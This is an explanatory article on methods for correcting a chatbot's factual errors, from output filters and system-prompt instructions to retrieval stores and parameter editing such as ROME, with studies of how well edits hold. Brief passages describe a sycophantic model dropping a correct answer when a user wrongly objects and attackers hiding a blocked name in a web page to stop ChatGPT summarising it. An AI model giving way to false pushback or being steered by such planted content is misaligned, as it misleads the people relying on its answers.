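| A person edits the answer | Readers of that text | As soon as the person has checked it | Nothing | Yes |
| The user objects | That user, usually for one conversation | Seconds | A right answer, if the user is mistaken | Yes |
| Output filter | Everyone, but only against the blocked words | Once the operator installs it | True statements, and people with the same name | Yes |
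| Fixed reply | Everyone who asks in matching words | Once the operator installs it | Proper answers to similar questions | Yes |
| System-prompt instruction | Everyone who asks about Kalai, if the model follows it | From the next conversation | Answers about other people's birthdays | Yes |
| Stored correction | Everyone who asks about Kalai, if the lookup works | From the next question | Answers about people with similar names | Yes |
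| Web search | Everyone whose question leads to a reliable page | Once such a page is online | A right answer, if the page is wrong | Yes |
| Knowledge edit | Everyone who uses the edited model | Seconds to compute, longer to test and release | Facts about similar people | The edit overrides it, but traces may remain |

Only the knowledge edit changes the model's parameters. With the other methods, the model can still produce 15 June whenever it doesn't receive the correction.

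### Editing the answer before anyone uses it

Suppose a journalist asks the chatbot for a biography of Kalai, and it gives the birthday as 15 June. She checks the date against a reliable source, corrects it and publishes the text. This kind of correction works with any model and can't damage any other answer. But it protects only her readers, and the next person who asks the chatbot may get 15 June again. She also has to repeat the check for every new text, because the chatbot may give her a different wrong date.

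### Objecting within the conversation

A user can also tell the chatbot that it is wrong. The software adds the objection to the conversation, and the model calculates its next answer from the whole text, with its parameters unchanged.

The result depends on how much the user knows. If the user writes only that 15 June is wrong, the model may offer 3 July instead. If the user adds that Kalai was born in autumn, about 90 dates remain, and a model that doesn't know the date and can't look it up has to guess among them or abstain. If the user supplies the full date, the model can repeat it for the rest of the conversation.

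A sycophantic model may also give up a correct date if the user wrongly objects to it. Whether the user is right or wrong, the correction doesn't change the answers other users get. Some chatbots keep notes about a user between conversations, so the correction lasts longer, but only for that user.

### Filtering the output

An output filter is software that compares the model's answer with a list of forbidden words or phrases. If it finds a match, it can delete the passage, replace the answer or end the conversation.

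In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had claimed that Hood had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, which belongs to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes, and he was never charged. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes OpenAI's apparent solution of making ChatGPT break off whenever his name came up. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* lists five other names that reportedly had the same effect: Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

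404 Media found that typing "David Mayer" or either of two law professors' names anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that users then had to open a new chat to continue. The error also appeared when people asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the filter was probably checking what ChatGPT wrote as well as what users typed.

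The block affected everyone called David Mayer. Techdirt thought the most likely reason was a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen member of ISIS, but OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in an AI Incident Database report, that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. OpenAI removed that block within days. According to the same report, attackers could exploit such filters, for example by hiding a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

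An operator who filtered answers about Kalai's birthday would face a similar choice between blocking too much and too little. Blocking "Adam Kalai" would stop the false date but also every answer about his research. Blocking "15 June" would stop the chatbot from saying when King John agreed to Magna Carta. The operator could block only answers that contain both, but the filter would then miss "He was born on 15 June", which omits the name, and "June 15th", unless someone had listed that form too. It would also let through other wrong birthdays, such as 3 July and 1 January.

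### Fixing the reply to a question

The operator can instead write a reply in advance. Software compares each question with a list of stored questions and, if it finds a match, sends the prepared reply without running the model. If the list contains "When was Adam Kalai born?", everyone who asks in those words gets the same correct date. A differently worded question, such as "What is Kalai's birthday?", doesn't match, so the model answers it and may get the date wrong.

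Applying a correction to similarly worded questions helps, but has limits. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), Mitchell, Lin and colleagues tested this with T5-large, an early Google language model. For each correction, they recorded the numbers the model computed while reading the original question, then returned the corrected answer to any new question that produced similar numbers. This gave the right answer to 94% of simple rewordings, but only 52% of a harder set that included true-or-false questions.

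One prepared answer can't fit every question that depends on a fact. "When was Kalai born?" needs a date, whereas "Was Kalai born on 15 June?" needs "no". Looser matching also catches questions it shouldn't. On the harder set, the method changed 13% of the answers the researchers wanted to leave alone.

### Adding an instruction to the system prompt

The operator can also put a correction in the system prompt, which OpenAI changed in its first repair of GPT-4o. For the birthday, the operator could add a sentence such as "Adam Tauman Kalai, the computer scientist, was born on", followed by the right date. The model reads this sentence with the user's question, so it can use the fact to answer questions with many wordings, including true-or-false questions.

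The change takes effect as soon as the operator starts using the new prompt, but the model may not follow the new instruction, or may apply it too widely. For example, if the operator doesn't know the right date and writes "Do not give Adam Kalai's birthday", the chatbot might become reluctant to give other researchers' birthdays.

The method also takes more computation as corrections accumulate, because the model has to process all of them in every conversation. A thousand corrections of 30 tokens each would add 30,000 tokens to every request, even one unrelated to any of the corrections.

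### Looking up a stored correction

Software can avoid this cost by keeping the corrections outside the prompt and adding only the relevant ones. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, built such a system around GPT-3. It mainly dealt with misunderstood questions. If a user asked for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 answered "wood", the user could explain that "similar to" meant similar in meaning. The system then did the following:

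1. It stored the original question together with the user's explanation.
2. When a new question arrived, it searched the store for the most similar earlier question.
3. If the similarity was above a set threshold, it added the stored explanation to the new question.
4. GPT-3 answered the expanded question.

In tests with simulated users, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of questions about words correctly without the store of corrections and 98% with it. Putting as many recent corrections as would fit into every prompt raised the figure from 37% to 80%, and cost about three times as much as looking up a single correction. When the task was unscrambling words, the two methods did about equally well (91% with the full prompt and 90% with the lookup).

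For factual questions, the researchers assumed an expert who knew the right answers. Whenever GPT-3 was wrong, the system stored the question with the correct answer. It added the eight most similar stored questions and their answers to each new prompt, and accuracy rose as the store grew. To correct Kalai's birthday the same way, someone would store "When was Adam Kalai born?" with the right date, and the system would retrieve this when another user asked about it.

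A store of corrections shared by all users would protect them from errors that someone had already corrected, but it would also spread any false corrections. Madaan and colleagues assumed that nobody would give hostile feedback, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for a public system. An operator would need to check each correction before sharing it, or use it only for the person who supplied it.

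### Testing whether a question falls in scope

The hardest part of using a stored correction is deciding which questions it applies to. Mitchell and colleagues call these questions the correction's scope. The scope of Kalai's birthday includes "What is Kalai's birthday?" and "Was Kalai born in June?", but not a question about the birthday of another researcher, however similar the wording. Their system, SERAC, tests the scope with one small model and writes the corrected answer with another:

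- The scope classifier estimates, for each stored correction, the probability that the new question falls within its scope. SERAC selects the correction with the highest probability, called β.
- If β is below 0.5, the original model answers as if there were no corrections.
- If β is 0.5 or higher, the counterfactual model reads the question and the selected correction, and its answer replaces the original model's.

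In the faster version of the classifier, a language model converts the question and the correction into two points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The estimated probability is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the points. It is 1 when the points coincide and falls below 0.5 when they are more than about 0.83 apart.

The researchers tested SERAC on T5-large with ten corrections at a time. On the harder set of questions, it answered 91% of the in-scope questions correctly and changed only 3% of its answers to out-of-scope questions. Most of the errors came from the scope classifier, which recognised 86% of the hardest in-scope questions. The counterfactual model answered 99% of those questions correctly when it received the correction.

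The classifier had particular trouble with numbers. In a fact-checking test that contained many quantities, it recognised only 71% of closely related claims as out of scope. The researchers suggest that a single point may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. Claims about dates can also differ by a single number, so a store of corrected birthdays might have similar problems.

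The separate counterfactual model was essential. When the researchers gave the retrieved correction directly to T5-large, it correctly answered only 28% of the harder in-scope questions, because nobody had trained it to use corrections. Newer chatbots follow supplied text much better, so they would probably score higher.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, combined these ideas in a system called KEDAS. It stores each correction as a question with its answer, a plain statement, and the same statement with an alternative name. A correction to Kalai's birthday might be stored as "When was Adam Kalai born?" with the date, "Adam Kalai was born on [date]", and "A. T. Kalai was born on [date]". This gives a later search more chances to find a match. A trained filter then discards retrieved corrections that don't fit the question.

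If a relevant correction remains, KEDAS switches on a small set of extra parameters trained beforehand to make the model use corrections. Otherwise, the original model answers. An earlier method used the specially trained model for every question, which also changed answers unrelated to any correction.

### Searching the web

A chatbot with web search can find the right date even if nobody has stored it. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the user's question before the model answers. If Kalai put his birthday on his own website, the chatbot could find it without the operator's help once the search engine had indexed the page.

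This protects people only when the chatbot searches and finds a reliable page about the right person. A page with a false date, or one about somebody else with the same name, could lead the chatbot to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The model may also misuse good passages. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes ignored the text they had retrieved. In the TruthRL experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers to more than half of the questions even when it was given documents, until the researchers trained it to abstain when unsure.

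### Finding where to edit a model

A knowledge edit changes the model itself. The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

They first identified which parts of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, matter for recalling a fact. They gave it the beginnings of 1,000 factual sentences, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the numbers representing the subject ("The Space Needle"), which cut the average probability of the right word from 27% to 8%. They restored the original numbers at one point in the model at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

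A language model passes each token through successive stages of calculation, called layers. Restoring a single middle layer's numbers at the last token of the subject's name recovered nearly half of the lost probability on average. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately.

### The idea behind ROME

ROME treats part of one such layer as a table that returns a value for every key. The key is a list of numbers that the layer computes when it reaches the end of a subject's name. The layer multiplies the key by W, a matrix of parameters, to get the value, which is another list of numbers. Later layers use the value to predict what comes next. To correct the birthday, ROME has to change W so that the key for "Adam Kalai" returns a value that leads the model to the right date.

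The calculation uses these symbols:

- W is the original matrix, and Ŵ is the edited one.
- K contains the keys of the existing entries as its columns, and V contains their values.
- k\* is the key for Adam Kalai, and v\* is the new value it should return.
- C is KKᵀ, which measures how heavily the existing keys use each combination of numbers. The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

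The researchers obtain k\* by running the model on various random openings followed by the subject's name, and averaging the resulting keys. For v\*, they search for a value that makes the model predict the new answer. They also penalise values that change how the model completes "Adam Kalai is a", so that the edit preserves the model's basic description of him.

ROME then looks for the Ŵ that makes

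‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible, while Ŵk\* = v\*

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first part keeps the old keys returning their old values as closely as possible, and the second makes Kalai's key return exactly the new one. If W already fitted the old entries as well as any matrix could, this amounts to minimising ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖², the smallest change to W when changes that affect many existing keys count for more. The solution is

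Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the value the layer should return for Kalai minus the value it returns now. The denominator scales the change so that the edited layer returns exactly the value it should.

A small example with two-number keys and single-number values shows how the weighting works. Suppose Kalai's key is (1, 1), and W returns 2 where it should return 7. The two entries of W must rise by 5 in total. Suppose C is 4 for the first number in the keys and 1 for the second, with no overlap between them, because the existing keys use the first number more. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), Λ is 5/1.25 = 4, and ROME adds 1 to the first entry of W and 4 to the second. An even split would have added 2.5 to each. With ROME, the value returned for an existing key of (1, 0) is off by 1 instead of 2.5. But the value for a key of (0, 1) is off by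 4, so the edit can still distort a fact whose key relies mostly on the second number.

### What a ROME edit changes

To test ROME, the researchers inserted false facts, which the model was unlikely to know already. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96% of reworded prompts. For related subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the original fact was still more probable in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40%.

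These scores compare only two answers. For a birthday, they would show that the right date had become more probable than 15 June, but 1 January might still be more probable than either. The researchers also didn't study numerical knowledge, so ROME may work less well for dates than for cities or professions.

An edit can also lead to new false statements. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit affected more than one sentence, but the model made up the details. It may also invent details about a corrected birthday. An edit works in only one direction. After a successful edit, the model might give Kalai's correct birthday but still fail to name him when asked which computer scientist was born on that date.

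The false association may not disappear either. ROME adds an update to W without identifying and deleting the old fact, so anyone who knows the update can subtract it and recover the original matrix. The update is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this pattern can reveal which layer was edited, and how the edited matrix can help identify the kind of fact.

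Other layers may still favour the old answer. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained corrections into 160 places in Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and nearly all could hold the new facts. A successful edit in one layer therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the old fact there.

### Faster edits and repeated edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, but researchers have since developed methods for making many corrections. Yang and colleagues fine-tune only a small part of the model, usually one matrix in one layer, and go through all the corrections repeatedly in small batches. Earlier attempts often taught the model one correction before starting the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones.

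On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their method took less than a second per correction, compared with about ten seconds for MEMIT, a successor to ROME. Before releasing the edited model, an operator would still need to check that it had kept its other abilities. Only someone with access to the parameters can make such an edit, so a business that rents a model from its developer usually has to use one of the other methods.

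Repeated edits can damage a matrix even if each one is small. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, found that adding one update after another increased the overall size of the numbers in the matrix and its condition number, which measures how much a matrix can magnify small errors. Models whose matrices changed this way became worse at learning corrections and at other tasks.

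Xu and colleagues therefore multiply the matrix by another one instead of adding to it. The second matrix only rotates or reflects the values, without stretching them, so the original matrix's size and condition number stay the same however many corrections follow. But a rotation acts on every value the layer returns. The method must move Kalai's value close to its target while changing the others as little as possible, so unlike ROME, it doesn't guarantee that his key will return exactly the new value.

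## Does a correction hold when the question changes?

A correction to a model's parameters usually holds when somebody repeats the original question. It holds less often when the wording changes, and it often fails on questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Researchers disagree about how much thousands of these edits harm the rest of the model. Corrections kept outside the model as text have done better in direct comparisons, although they also fail on many questions that depend on the new fact.

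### Four kinds of test question

Suppose an operator has replaced 15 June with the right date for Adam Kalai's birthday. Researchers would check the correction with four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | What the model should answer | Usual name of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected question | "When was Adam Kalai born?" | The right date | Reliability or efficacy |
| A paraphrase | "What is Adam Kalai's birthday?" | The right date | Generalization |
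| A consequence | "Was Adam Kalai born in the first half of the year?" | "No", because his birthday is in autumn | Portability |
| An unrelated question | "When was Albert Einstein born?" | The same as before the edit | Locality or specificity |

Each score is the percentage of questions that the model passes. For unrelated questions, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a pass as giving the same answer as before the edit, so an unedited model should score 100%. But one of the paper's unedited models scores 15.5%, which suggests that the researchers counted right answers instead. A low score may therefore mean only that the model never knew the answers, so the damage from an edit has to be measured against the unedited model's score.

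### Facts that depend on the edited one

Soon after ROME, the method that edits one fact by changing a matrix in one layer, researchers began studying how an edit affects related answers. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a set of questions that require the model to combine an edited fact with others. If an edit changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya, for example, the model should also answer that he was born in Africa. Cohen and colleagues studied such "ripple effects" more broadly in 2024. Both groups found that models often gave the edited fact correctly but didn't adjust the answers that depended on it.

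This is unsurprising, because ROME's calculation doesn't include the continent, the nationality or anything else that follows from the new fact. Ren and colleagues note that many later studies still did not test these consequences.

### How tests exaggerated success

Studies of editing often reported near-perfect scores, even on paraphrases. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual test with a more realistic one, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, ROME succeeded on the corrected question 95.5% of the time in the usual test and 58.5% in the more realistic one. Its success rate on paraphrases fell from 74.4% to 41.1%. MEND, a method that uses a second network to calculate the edit, dropped from 94.2% to 33.3% on the corrected question.

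A testing practice called teacher forcing explains much of the gap. Suppose the corrected answer to "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?" is "John Russell Hind". In normal use, the model continues from the words it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct preceding words at every step. A model that would have started with "Karl" is given "John" instead, and can still be marked correct for continuing with "Russell Hind". A user who asks the same question may still read that Karl Ludwig Harding discovered the asteroid.

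Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored the same edits with and without teacher forcing. They edited 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, using questions from ZsRE, a standard collection for this research. With AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to limit its changes to directions that don't affect other facts, the model answered 96.2% of the corrected questions under teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. With UltraEdit, a faster method, it answered 89.9% and 58.5%. Even the unedited model scored higher with teacher forcing, at 45.7% compared with 18.1% without it.

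### When the old answer returns

Gu and colleagues also gave the edited models a choice between the old answer and the new one. After an edit about which fictional universe Superman belongs to, the model wrote "DC Universe" when asked directly, but picked its original answer, "New Gods", when offered both. The researchers call this surface compliance.

The unedited model picked the new answer 33.7% of the time. Editing with AlphaEdit raised this to 79.4%, but editing with UltraEdit raised it only to 37.3%. The researchers conclude that some edits lead a model to imitate the new answer without replacing the old one. That may be too strong, since a model can fail a multiple-choice question for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. The failure still matters because people ask questions such as "Was he born in June or October?"

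Text in the prompt could also undo an edit. When the researchers added a passage that supported the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit picked the new one only 5.9% of the time. An edited chatbot that searches the web and finds an outdated page could therefore repeat the original mistake. When the passage supported the new answer, the unedited model picked that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than the AlphaEdit model did without a passage. Supplying the fact as text worked better than editing it in, at least when the text was relevant and clear.

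Some corrections later need to be changed, either because the facts change or because the correction was wrong. To test this, Gu and colleagues edited each fact three times, first to the right answer, then to a false one, and then back to the right one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the right answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third, because the false edit had left lasting effects.

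Edits to medical facts seem to have similar limits. *Beyond Memorization* reports that editing short answers into a model often produced superficial changes that didn't carry over to other questions. Training the model on an explanation as well as the answer gave better results.

### What happens as edits accumulate

A company that corrected facts this way would make many edits to the same model. Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why this could cause widespread damage. Inside a model, each token is a list of thousands of numbers. These lists vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The researchers measure an edit's effect in each direction as

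relative distortion = size of the change / typical size of the values in that direction

A change of 0.01 is 1% of a typical value of 1, but ten times a typical value of 0.001. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the values vary more than 100 million times as much in the strongest direction as in the weakest, so even a small edit can be much larger than the typical values in the weak directions. If every edit shifts the values the same way, 1,000 edits distort them 1,000 times as much as one.

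The formula doesn't show that the weak directions affect the model's answers. With ROME, larger distortions accompanied worse scores on the corrected questions (a rank correlation of −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). With AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20 and could easily be due to chance. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that others could disprove.

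They then tested edits on several models without teacher forcing and compared them with corrections stored outside the model. The table gives the results for a small reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Llama 8B. SCR stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. GRACE also keeps its corrections outside the original parameters, but as numbers.

| | Corrected question | Paraphrase | Consequence | Unrelated question |
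|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| ROME, many edits | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit, many edits | 46.0% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| GRACE, many corrections | 38.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| SCR, many corrections | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 15.5% |

ROME severely damaged the model as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit kept the new facts about as well as after a single edit, but it roughly halved the score on unrelated questions and barely improved answers to questions about the consequences of those facts. It did better on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model. After the full ZsRE set of edits, it scored 69.5% on the corrected questions and 55.5% on paraphrases, but only 8.6% on questions about consequences.

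SCR did best throughout and didn't change the unrelated answers, but it still missed more than half of the consequences. GRACE also keeps corrections outside the model, but it did nothing for paraphrases, so keeping them there isn't enough. Unlike an edit, retrieval slows every answer, because the software has to search the store and the model has to read more text.

The researchers describe cases in which an edited reasoning model began with the right answer but drifted back to the old fact while writing out its reasoning. Some models invented plausible explanations to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

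### Evidence that edits can last

Other researchers have made far more corrections without ruining the model. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier studies had implemented fine-tuning badly. They divided 1,000 corrections into five groups and taught them to Llama 3 8B. When they finished each correction before starting the next, as earlier studies had, the model's success rate on the first group had fallen to 51% by the end. When they went through all the corrections five times, the success rate for every group ended at 97% or higher.

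Their largest test made 100,000 corrections to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. Without teacher forcing, the edited model gave the corrected answer to 99.8% of the original questions, and its average on general tests of knowledge, language and mathematics fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. But it gave the corrected answer to just 57.6% of the paraphrased questions, so a user who worded a question differently would often have missed the correction. The researchers suggest training on several wordings of each fact, which helped in a smaller experiment. They didn't test whether the model could also answer questions about the consequences of a corrected fact.

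Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied why UltraEdit and another recent method keep working through long series of edits. Both methods calculate how a layer's output should change to produce the new answer, then rescale that change using the average and spread of all the changes calculated so far. The rescaling removes what the edits have in common and keeps any single update from becoming too large. Updates for unrelated facts then tend to point in different directions, so a later one is less likely to undo an earlier one.

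As edits accumulate, the estimates of the average and spread improve, and early edits can make later ones more successful. The researchers built on this with StableEdit, a method that first makes some practice edits to get good estimates. After StableEdit made 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, the model scored 90.6% on corrected questions and 88.4% on paraphrases. The researchers also ran series of up to 2 million edits on other collections.

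The edited model still often failed on questions about the consequences of a correction. After about 20,000 edits with StableEdit, Mistral 7B, a French open model, scored 78.9% on the corrected questions but only 37.2% on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Without the rescaling, the edits had almost no effect, and the model scored 39.1% and 29.9%. If those scores are close to the unedited model's, editing roughly doubled the score on the corrected questions but added only about 7 points on the multi-step ones.

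The method in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running total of the information from earlier edits, so that each update gives the same result as solving for every edit at once. In theory, this puts a fixed limit on the overall size of the edited parameters, which can keep growing with older methods. After 10,000 separate edits, Qwen3-8B answered 91.3% of the corrected questions in CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, but only 49.0% of the paraphrases. Its scores on general language tests hardly changed.

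### Why the studies disagree

Differences in scoring account for a large part of the disagreement. Three of the studies tested UltraEdit on Llama 3 8B with ZsRE questions, and obtained very different results:

| Study | Number of edits | Teacher forcing | Corrected question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 1,000 | Yes | 89.9% | 83.1% |
| Gu and colleagues | 1,000 | No | 58.5% | 49.2% |
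| Yang and colleagues | 3,000 | No | 34.9% | 22.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | Probably | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Ma and colleagues made the most edits and reported the highest scores. They say they based their choice of measures on earlier work, and their scores closely match those that Gu and colleagues obtained with teacher forcing. Ma and colleagues tested all the methods in the same way, so their results are good evidence that rescaling prevents collapse. The results are much weaker evidence that a user would get the right answer nine times out of ten.

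Teacher forcing can't explain the results of Yang and colleagues, who didn't use it. Wanli Yang was also the lead author of *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which exposed the inflated scores, and later developed a method that does well without them. Yang's results differ from those of Ren and colleagues because the two groups tested different methods. Ren and colleagues conclude that editing parameters consistently harms a model, but the version of fine-tuning they tested trains only on the last token of each answer, which according to Yang and colleagues barely works under any procedure. Ren and colleagues also tested AdaLoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, and it scored zero once edits accumulated. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order of training raised AdaLoRA's success on 1,000 corrections from 3.8% to 90.5%.

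Results also depend on the model. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit correctly answered 64.5% of the corrected questions on Llama 3 8B but only 3.3% on Mistral 7B. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that changing the measure, the scoring procedure or the number of edits made at once could change which method scored best.

The studies also measure success differently. The more optimistic ones show that a model can take in thousands of corrections and keep its general abilities, while the more pessimistic ones test whether it uses the new facts in other contexts. Both sets of findings can be right, and the optimistic studies' own figures for paraphrases and multi-step questions support this reading. None of these studies compares SCR with the strongest recent editing methods, so whether it outperforms them is untested.

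### Full Fact's trial with published corrections

The experiments so far used models that researchers could edit or supply with text. Most people who spot a chatbot's mistake can't do either, but they can publish the truth and hope the chatbot finds it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether this works in a trial that began in February 2026.

Shortly before publishing a fact-check, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini, judged the answers, and asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and videos. For example, most of the models said that an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real.

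Some answers improved after the fact-check appeared. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. When asked about an AI-generated image of Earth that people had attributed to the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models still gave false information.

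One of Grok's corrections came with a new mistake. Asked whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, it correctly said no, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check, Grok dropped that claim but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. A test that checked only for the original error would have counted this as a success.

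OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, the channel developers use to connect their own software, and OpenAI said this wasn't the ordinary ChatGPT experience. It also pointed out that some questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. Google said the trial had used "out-of-date Gemini models" that were unrepresentative of what most people use, and that the answers consistently debunked the same claims when it put them to the Gemini website. X, which Full Fact approached about Grok, didn't respond.

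These objections are reasonable as far as the number of errors goes. A chatbot's website may use a newer model or search the web more readily, and a model that can't open a link can't inspect the picture, though it could say so instead of declaring the picture real. Full Fact replied that outsiders can't tell which version people are using, and one of the three Gemini models it tested, 3.1 Pro, came from what Full Fact described as Google's latest generation. Google ran its own check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so that check can't show what the website would have answered before.

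The trial also can't show how often chatbots make such errors, because the published account reports 39 errors but not the total number of answers. Full Fact had chosen the claims because they were misleading people, so they weren't typical of what people ask.

It is even harder to tell how many of the improvements came from the fact-checks. Some answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is fairly good evidence that the articles helped. In other cases, the chatbot may have found another news report, or simply answered differently the second time.

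Full Fact's later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, shows how likely that last explanation is. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several gave the right year for England's latest major football trophy (2025) on some days and the wrong year (2022) on others. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on half of all days, whatever anyone publishes. If it was wrong before a fact-check, it would still have an even chance of being right afterwards.

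To separate the two effects, a tester would have to ask each question several times before and after the fact-check is published, and do the same for similar false claims that nobody has fact-checked. Varying the wording and asking follow-up questions would also help, because a chatbot that finds the fact-check when asked about a "Ryanair window picture" may not find it when asked what happened on the flight.

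## How many errors can case-by-case correction reach?

A correction fixes only one fact, even if it holds however the question is worded, and somebody has to notice the error first. An operator can wait for complaints and fix the answers people report, which takes little work but leaves most rare errors uncorrected. Or the operator can have a person review every answer before anyone uses it. This covers rare questions too, but it takes far more work, and reviewers also miss errors.

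### Waiting for complaints

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million distinct questions, each in inverse proportion to its rank: the second question half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The chatbot answers every question wrongly until the operator fixes it, and every fix works. If the operator starts with the most common questions, the share of wrong answers that the first k corrections remove is

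(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The bottom line adds up to about 14.39. For 1,000 corrections the top line is about 7.49, which gives 52%.

| Corrections made | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 56,000 | 80% |
| 237,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The first 1,000 corrections remove more than half of the wrong answers. Ten times as many remove only about 16 percentage points more, and removing the last 10% takes about 763,000 corrections.

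The example overstates how much case-by-case correction achieves, because models seldom get the most common facts wrong. Suppose instead that the chatbot already answers the 10,000 most common questions correctly and gets all the others wrong. Fixing the 1,000 most common errors would remove only about 2% of the wrong answers, and removing 80% of them would take about 388,000 corrections.

It also assumes that the operator knows about every error. Suppose people ask a million questions a day and one in 1,000 users who receive a wrong answer reports it. The question ranked 1,000th comes up about 69 times a day, so the first report should arrive after about two weeks. If Adam Kalai's birthday ranked 500,000th, somebody would ask for it about once a week, and the first report would take about 20 years on average. Kalai might see the error and report it himself, but most facts don't have anyone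 checking them.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2024

Google manually removed the AI Overviews about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. PYMNTS's *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After ‘Glue on Pizza’ Glitch* reported that the widely shared results were disappearing by 26 May 2024. Days later, Google explained in *AI Overviews* what had gone wrong and listed broader changes.

According to Google, practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Hardly any serious web page discussed the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the Overview relied on that copy. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Publicity probably made these rare questions common for a while, which made their answers worth fixing individually. Removing those answers did nothing for other questions that might lead to a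 satirical page.

Some of the complaints were false. Google said that many of the screenshots were fakes, including one type that showed advice to smoke during pregnancy. PYMNTS had listed that advice among the results that "apparently" came from Google. An operator who acts on complaints therefore has to check the complaint as well as the answer.

Google wrote that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one", and said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of query where they had been less helpful. Such changes can prevent errors that nobody has reported yet, but they can also suppress good summaries, since a rule against forum posts also excludes the sound advice in them.

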